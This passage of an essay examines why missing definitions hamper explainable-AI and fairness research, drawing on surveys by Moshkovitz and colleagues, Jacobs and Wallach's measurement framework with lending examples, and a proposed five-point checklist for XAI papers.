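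The researchers checked the language model's accuracy by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 70% to 96%. The finding that most papers propose new methods would hold even with a fair number of errors, but a few errors could substantially change the 11% figures. If the language model gave the wrong answer 12% of the time on every question, it would report formal definitions in about 12% of papers even if none had any. It could also have missed some definitions.

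The sample is also broader than the paper's target. Moshkovitz and colleagues use "XAI" for post hoc explanations and mainly criticise methods that are supposed to help users. But about twice as many papers in the sample claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by design as claimed to be mainly about post hoc explanations. The researchers point out that, without an accepted definition, they could identify papers on explainability only by what the papers claimed, which makes the lack of definitions harder to measure.

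They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post hoc explanations. About 71% worked in academia and 18% in industry, so the answers reflect researchers more than companies. Feature attribution was the most widely used type of explanation, and the 24 people who used it named 16 different techniques. Eighteen of the 34 had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and only 10 because rigorous research supported it.

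Fifteen people did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and fifteen found it hard to understand the results or explain them to users. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those assumed they were because they matched expectations. Four had run a user study. Yet 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. People who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and earlier research found that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. But the methods may also be useful for some jobs, such as finding errors in data, even without a general theory of explanation.

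### How a missing definition does damage

The most direct effect of missing definitions is that researchers cannot compare results. Suppose two teams test an explanation that ranks debts as the most important input to a lender's model. One team replaces each applicant's debts with an average value and finds that the scores change a lot. The other retrains the model without debts and finds that it is almost as accurate, because missed payments carry much the same information. The explanation is faithful by the first test but not by the second. Neither team has made a mistake, since the first tested whether this model uses debts and the second tested whether any model would need them.

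Moshkovitz and colleagues think such ambiguity contributed to a long dispute about attention, a mechanism that determines how much weight a language model gives each word. The paper *Attention is not Explanation* appeared in 2019, and *Attention is not not Explanation* followed that year. More experiments could not settle whether attention explains a model's output until the two sides agreed on what an explanation has to do.

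Vague claims are also hard to refute. Suppose somebody says that linear models are interpretable. A critic could reply with Lipton's example of a model that predicts flu risk, in which the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, so a reader could easily misinterpret it. But the first person can answer that by "interpretable" they meant that the training procedure is well understood. The claim that explanations increase trust has the same weakness. If trust means confidence that a model performs well, accurate predictions should be enough to produce it. If it means feeling comfortable, a false but pleasant explanation would count as a success. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a review in which one in three XAI papers relied only on anecdotal evidence, which is much easier to defend when nobody has said what would count as failure.

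Legal duties are hard to test for the same reason. In 2016, when the GDPR was new, Lipton asked how anyone could prove that a legally required explanation was correct and "not merely appeasing". In CK's case, the Court of Justice did not decide how closely an explanation has to match the model. If the lender's explanations matched its model for 93% of applicants, a regulator would have no agreed standard for passing or failing them.

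People in industry told Dhaini and colleagues that they struggled to work out what the AI Act and similar rules required of them. Some confusion was to be expected, because the interviews took place between December 2023 and September 2024, when the Act was very new. Courts also often clarify vague laws over time, though this can be slow, as it was for CK.

Finally, people from different disciplines can misread each other. Mulligan and colleagues use the COMPAS dispute as their main example. Legislators had turned to risk scores to make the courts fairer by reducing the effect of judges' biases. ProPublica and Northpointe then argued about whether the scores themselves were fair. A senior judge took yet another view, telling the sociologist Angèle Christin that two courts could reach different decisions in the same case and both be just, because some things cannot be quantified. Christin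 also found that probation officers changed the inputs until a defendant got the score they thought was right. Where this happens, even a perfectly fair score might be little evidence that the courts treat defendants fairly.

Researchers do not even share a definition of "algorithm". To most computer scientists, it means a precise procedure that turns inputs into outputs. Some social scientists also include the people who design, sell and use the procedure. A computer scientist might therefore call an algorithm neutral and its data biased, while a sociologist who agrees on every fact about the system might call the algorithm biased.

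### Whether definitions are the real problem

Some researchers think that concepts such as fairness should stay open to debate. Mulligan and colleagues warn against rigid definitions, because people reasonably disagree about what fairness requires and their views change. A fixed definition can also favour whoever writes it. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed research on trustworthiness and concluded that people with the power to define the word shape its meaning. If lenders could define fairness as predictive parity, for example, they could dismiss complaints about unequal error rates as irrelevant.

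Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, agree that fairness is an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people hold different and sometimes conflicting views of what it is. But they think researchers can still measure it if they say which view they are using. This seems right for research, where each study can choose its own definition. It is less helpful to a regulator, who eventually has to choose one definition and apply it to everybody.

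Another objection is that useful methods often come before theory. Engineers built successful neural networks before anybody understood why they worked, so perhaps XAI researchers should keep inventing methods and let the definitions follow. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that neural network researchers could clearly see progress because better networks made fewer errors on shared tests. XAI has no such measure, so researchers cannot tell which new methods to keep. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not want researchers to stop developing methods, but they think work on foundations may achieve more than even a long series of small improvements.

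Their reply is strong against methods that claim to explain models in general. It is weaker when an explanation has a specific purpose, because researchers can measure how well the explanation serves it. For example, researchers could show that LIME helped people choose the better of two text classifiers without having a theory of explanation. XAI researchers may therefore need well-defined tasks more than a definition of "explanation".

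Fairness research also shows the limits of formal definitions. It has had precise measures since at least 2011 and now has more than 100. Researchers needed that precision to prove that some of the measures conflict, but it was not enough to determine which measure to use.

Incentives may explain the slow progress better than missing definitions do. User studies are slow and expensive, and a researcher who needs publications may do better to propose another method. Moshkovitz and colleagues partly accept this. They suggest that cost deters machine learning researchers from running user studies, and they want reviewers to give proper credit for defining a problem or designing an evaluation. Their figures also fit this explanation, although they don't make the connection themselves. Papers at CVPR and ACL gave fewer formal definitions than papers at the main conferences but reported more user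 studies. The samples were small, but this suggests that researchers can run user studies without a formal definition if they have other reasons to.

Researchers could test whether missing definitions or incentives are the main obstacle by comparing work on two types of explanation. Counterfactual explanations have had a precise aim since 2017. Concept-based explanations describe a model in terms of ideas such as "stripes" or "missed payments", but researchers have not agreed on what a concept is. Research on both has much the same reviewers and funders. If missing definitions are the main obstacle, researchers who study counterfactuals should already be comparing their results more directly and building on each other's work more often than those who study concepts. If both areas are equally fragmented, incentives are a more likely cause.

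A conference could also pay for user studies without asking for better definitions. If many more researchers then ran them, cost had probably been the obstacle. The existing survey can't show whether it was, because it recorded what papers claimed rather than whether later researchers could use the results.

### Separating a concept from its measurement

Jacobs and Wallach propose distinguishing a concept that nobody can observe directly from the measurement used to represent it, as social scientists have done for decades. Researchers should describe the concept, state the assumptions that connect it to the measurement, and test those assumptions before anyone relies on the results.

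A lender might define "creditworthiness" as the ability and willingness to repay a loan on the agreed terms, and measure it by whether an applicant has missed a payment in the past two years. The lender is assuming that people who can and will repay don't miss payments, and that everyone else does. Writing this assumption down makes it easier to see that someone who has never borrowed will have no missed payments, whether or not they would repay a loan, and that a bank's error can give a reliable borrower a bad record.

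The next step is to check that the measurement is reliable, meaning that it stays the same if the person's circumstances have not changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a failure of this kind in Universal Credit, a British benefit. The system calculated a claimant's income over a month that began when they applied. Someone who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on 30 March and 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in one month, and so lose money they needed. The developers might have found the fault by calculating the same person's income from several starting dates.

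A measurement can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing, so the lender also has to check its validity. It could compare missed payments with another measure of creditworthiness, such as a credit agency's score. Agreement would be weak evidence if both used the same records, just as two risk scores based on arrests can agree and both be poor measures of crime. The lender could also check whether missed payments predict something outside the loan records, such as whether people pay their rent, and whether the measure picks up something else, such as irregular paydays. It should consider the consequences of using the measure too, because a refused applicant may turn to a more expensive lender and miss payments as a result. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, so the lender would have to weigh the results rather than expect a pass or fail.

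Disagreements about fairness can concern how to measure it or what it means. Two researchers who agree that fairness means protecting innocent defendants from wrongful detention can use evidence to decide which statistic captures that best. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about what defendants and the courts should be able to expect from a fair score. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate such questions openly as questions of value. Conducting the debate in mathematics makes it harder for the people most affected to take part.

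Mulligan and colleagues offer a less formal aid, a set of questions for multidisciplinary teams. The questions cover the theory of fairness behind a system, its relation to society, who or what can act unfairly, whom fairness should protect, what it should provide, and the context. A team that answered them before choosing a measure of fairness would at least discover its disagreements early.

These ideas have spread slowly. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which applies them to tests of AI agents, reports that researchers still give little attention to validity when they evaluate AI.

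### A checklist for XAI papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose five requirements for papers on explainability. A paper about explaining loan refusals might fail or meet them as follows:

| Requirement | Fails | Meets |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | "The method makes credit models understandable" | The method finds the smallest change in debts or savings that would reverse a refusal |
| Falsifiable claim | "The explanations are intuitive" | Applicants who receive these suggestions will succeed more often when they reapply |
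| Faithfulness | A chart that looks plausible | The researchers run every suggested change through the lender's model and report how many reverse the refusal |
| Practical application | "The method helps trust" | Refused applicants use the suggestions to decide what to change |
| Evaluation in context | A stability score | A trial compares applicants who receive the suggestions with applicants who receive only a list of reasons |

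Few papers could meet all five requirements, but Moshkovitz and colleagues give examples for each one from existing work. They also suggest a cheaper substitute for some user studies. Researchers could first test whether an automatic measure, such as stability, predicts how well people do a particular task with the explanations. If loan officers catch more errors when explanations are more stable, later papers on the same task could report stability instead of recruiting loan officers. The result might not apply to loan applicants, who use explanations for a different purpose.

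Nobody yet knows whether the checklist would improve research. Authors could fill it in carelessly, as many developers do with model cards, unless reviewers rejected papers for vague answers. A precise answer can also be wrong, as the US health care algorithm's exact target was. XAI researchers could make the same mistake by defining a good explanation as a stable one and then measuring stability perfectly. Reviewers would therefore also have to ask, as Jacobs and Wallach do, whether the researchers measured what they set out to study.
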